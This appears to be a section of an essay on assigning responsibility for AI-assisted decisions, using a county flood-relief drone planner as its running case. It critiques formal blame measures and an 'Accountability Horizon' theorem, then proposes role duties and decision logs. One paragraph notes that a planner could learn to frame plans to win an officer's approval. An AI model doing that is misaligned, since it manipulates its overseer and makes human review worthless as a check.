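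Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, that takes account of what a person knew. It averages the person's degree of responsibility over the situations that person considered possible. If the officer thought there was only a 10% chance that approving Plan A would harm the village, the degree of blame is 0.1, although the degree of responsibility was 1. The measure doesn't settle whether the officer should have known better, so an officer who never looked at the scores could get a low degree of blame through carelessness.

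### Checking responsibility before the drones fly

Parker and colleagues' categories can help someone choose what to do before any residents are harmed, as well as help an inquiry afterwards. A person anticipates responsibility if some possible course of events would make them responsible. To check for passive responsibility, a planning program runs two copies of the problem, with everyone else acting identically in both. It then searches for a case in which the person's intended plan leads to the harm and a different plan avoids it. This check is NP-complete, so it may be slow for large problems.

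In March, such a check would have shown that the board could be passively responsible for a score below 50 if it left out the floor. A floor of 50 would remove that possibility as long as some plan could meet it. Parker and colleagues also prove that an avoidable harm won't happen if everyone avoids plans for which they anticipate being passively responsible for it, even if they can't communicate. However, the two vehicles in their junction example could meet this condition by both waiting forever. Similarly, if a county required its drones only to avoid responsibility for collisions, they might all stay on the ground.

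Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, also shows that a rule that minimises the list of things you might be responsible for can pick the worse plan. Suppose you have made three promises. One plan always breaks the two most important ones. Another breaks only one of the three, but which one depends on what somebody else does. The second plan is better in every case, but the rule picks the first because its list contains two promises rather than three. Officers who ask "What could they blame me for?" may make the same mistake.

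Looking at each possible result separately works better. Parker's regret-minimising rule considers what an agent alone could have changed in each result and tries to make the worst case as mild as possible. In small simulations with two agents whose values differed sharply, pairs using one version of this rule averaged 20.3 points, against 19.0 for optimistic pairs, which assumed the best case. When the two agents shared the same values, the optimistic pairs did better, by 33.2 to 21.9. A joint planner that maximised the worse-off agent's score averaged 44.4 when values differed and 48.5 when they were shared. Parker describes this as work in progress, with one-step plans in random worlds, but the gap suggests that coordinating a plan helps more than having each agent protect itself.

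### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy, no legitimate way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. They model people and AI systems as a network in which arrows show who influences whom. For each type of outcome, a framework gives every person and system a share of responsibility. They require four things of the shares:

1. **Attributability:** only those with a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
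2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a set minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

An AI system's autonomy, a, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the probability that the system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains even if one knows the supervisor's beliefs. The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI system, such as an officer who reviews plans and a planner that learns from the reviews. If the smallest such loop has m members, and every AI system in these loops has an autonomy above

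1 − 1/m,

then no framework can meet all four requirements. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that because members of a loop must predict one another, nobody's foresight of certain outcomes can exceed 1 − a. Foreseeability then limits each share to 1 − a, and attributability gives nobody outside the loop a share. The shares therefore add up to at most m(1 − a), and above the threshold this is less than 1, so completeness fails.

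Suppose that 90% of the time the learning planner acts outside what the officer would approve, and that 80% of the uncertainty about its beliefs remains. Its autonomy is 0.72, well above the threshold of 0.5 for a loop of two. The officer and the planner can each take at most 28% of the responsibility, which leaves 44% unassigned. One of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples has eight trading programs and ten human staff. Its autonomy of 0.621 is just under the threshold of 0.667, so all the responsibility can be assigned, but at 0.700 a tenth of it would be unassigned.

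The algebra of the last step is correct, but the requirements conflict even without AI. If one person tosses a coin to decide which of two villages gets the only crate of medicine, each result has a probability of 0.5, so foreseeability limits that person's share of responsibility to 0.5, and there is nobody to take the rest. This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned when there is no feedback loop. Their argument assumes that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1, but in this example it adds up to only 0.5.

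This definition of foreseeability also poorly describes how people judge one another. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody on the way home. If the driver does kill somebody, this rule caps the driver's share of responsibility at 0.0001. Courts and ordinary people ask whether the driver should have recognised a serious risk, not whether the death was likely.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, so increasing one person's share must reduce someone else's. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability to support completeness, but under that doctrine each defendant can be liable for the whole harm. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the board and the officer likewise each had a degree of responsibility of 1.

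The limit on foresight is doubtful too. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from a limit on information, but people can predict a common outcome without much information. If a loop produces the same result on 99 nights out of 100, an observer who knows nothing about the planner's beliefs can still expect it with 99% confidence. A formula in their appendix includes the outcome's prior probability, but the limit they use omits it.

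The proof also doesn't justify leaving out everyone outside the loop. The board isn't a member of the loop because it never reacts to the officer during the night, but the planner uses the board's weights. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an outsider's action leaves the equations inside the loop unchanged. That may be true, but the equations can use the action as an input, and a different weight would produce a different plan. The same applies to a developer's choices if the model includes them.

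The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. With an autonomy of 0.8, full accountability is therefore impossible in the smaller loop but possible in the larger one, even if the eight added members foresee no more than the others. This is odd, because the problem of many hands suggests that adding members should make full accountability harder.

The simulations add no support for the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random networks and found unassigned responsibility in every network that was above the threshold and contained a loop, and in no network below the threshold. But they calculated the unassigned share as 1 − m(1 − a), which is positive exactly when a exceeds 1 − 1/m, so no other result was possible. They acknowledge that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency.

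Even if the theorem were sound, a county would still have several options. It could avoid feedback loops, reduce the planner's autonomy or make its reasoning easier to predict. It could also hold groups collectively responsible, an approach that Tibebu and Shemtaga leave for a companion paper. Another option they list is to keep the autonomy and hold one named overseer responsible, regardless of what that person caused or could foresee, which would deliberately create a moral crumple zone.

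Their advice about loops is sensible for a different reason. A planner that adapts to an officer's reactions could learn to present plans in ways that win approval, which would make the officer's approval weaker evidence that a plan is good. The county should at least keep the planner from adapting in this way until someone has reviewed the night's decisions.

### Who answers for what

The county can assign responsibility in advance by giving each role a duty along with the power and knowledge to carry it out. Li and colleagues propose checking whether the responsible party has the evidence and the authority to review, override and abort. In the flood case, the developer is the firm that wrote the planner, and the deployer is the county that put it into use.

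| Role | Duty | Power | Knowledge | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build and test a planner that applies the stated weights, rule and floors | Fix or withdraw the software | How the planner can fail and which situations nobody has tested | Versions, test results and known faults |
| Deployer | Decide when to use the planner, train officers and handle complaints | Suspend the planner, hire staff and pay compensation | Officers' error rates and who might be missing from the stakeholder list | Training, staffing, complaints and incidents |
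| Weight-setter (the board) | Choose and justify the weights, rule and floors | Change them at a review | Switch points, and shortfalls in past floods | Votes, reasons, objections and the tests the board saw |
| Overseer (the duty officer) | Review plans and act on serious risks | Choose another approved plan or stop the drones | Tonight's scores and alerts, and the time left to act | Each decision, its time and the reason |

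The table is most useful when a row shows a duty that someone lacks the means to carry out. If the officer has a duty to protect the village but the screen doesn't show the village's score, the county should either change the screen or remove that duty. If the developer had warned the county about the screen, most of the fault lies with the county. If the screen clearly showed that the village scored 20 and would score 52 under Plan B, an officer with ten minutes to spare has much more to explain.

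People should also accept their duties explicitly. Cranefield and Oren describe a proposal in which software agents are accountable only for goals they have accepted, and can state what resources they need before accepting. An officer could likewise accept a shift on condition that a second officer takes over after six hours. If the county refuses, the record should include that refusal.

Each duty needs a named person with the final say, but the village shouldn't have to find out who that is. The county can answer every complaint first, pay what it owes and recover part of the cost from the developer later. This keeps a dispute over their shares of the cost from delaying the insulin or the compensation.

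### The decision record

Records turn these assignments into something an inquiry can check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want links in both directions: people should know they are responsible when they make a decision, and anyone who starts from a harm should be able to find the decisions behind it. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes auditing the event itself, using records of who delegated which duties to an agent and what the agent then did, to trace the causes of a harm. For the November night, the county would need at least these entries:

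| Log entry | In the flood | What an inquiry can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with sources and times | River level, road reports, battery charge | Whether the planner had old or false information |
| Software version and settings | The exact planner and any random seed | Whether a rerun produces the same plans |
| Weights, rule and floors, with who approved them | Equal weights, weighted sum, no floor | What the board decided |
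| All plans found, with scores | A, B, C and D | What the residents could have had |
| What the officer saw, and when | Plan A, any alerts, ten minutes to act | What the officer could have known and done |
| The officer's decision and reason | Let Plan A fly | Whether the officer considered B |
| Orders sent and flights made | Both drones' routes | Whether the drones did as ordered |
| Results for each stakeholder | When the insulin arrived | Whether the predicted scores were right |

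With these entries, an investigator can rerun the planner and check that it returns Plan A, then add a floor of 50, keeping everything else the same, and see whether Plan B wins. The investigator can also replace the officer's approval with an override and compare the results. These reruns supply the numbers for the degrees and Shapley shares, but they require a log that contains more than the winning plan.

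Good records can also lead to a remedy when nobody deserves blame. In Cranefield and Oren's invented earthquake scenario, a robot delivers supplies hours late because it meets an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new survey. The robot explains that a rule allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour, sends urgent supplies by air and has the mapping drones postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. Days later several drones stop working, and the operator's own supervisor finds that the operator never asked a technician about postponing the maintenance. The supervisor could discover this only because the records covered the operator's decisions as well as the robots'.

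The county should therefore log its own decisions as strictly as the officer's. Someone independent of all four roles should hold a copy that none of them can alter, and villagers should be able to read it once households' names and medical details are removed.
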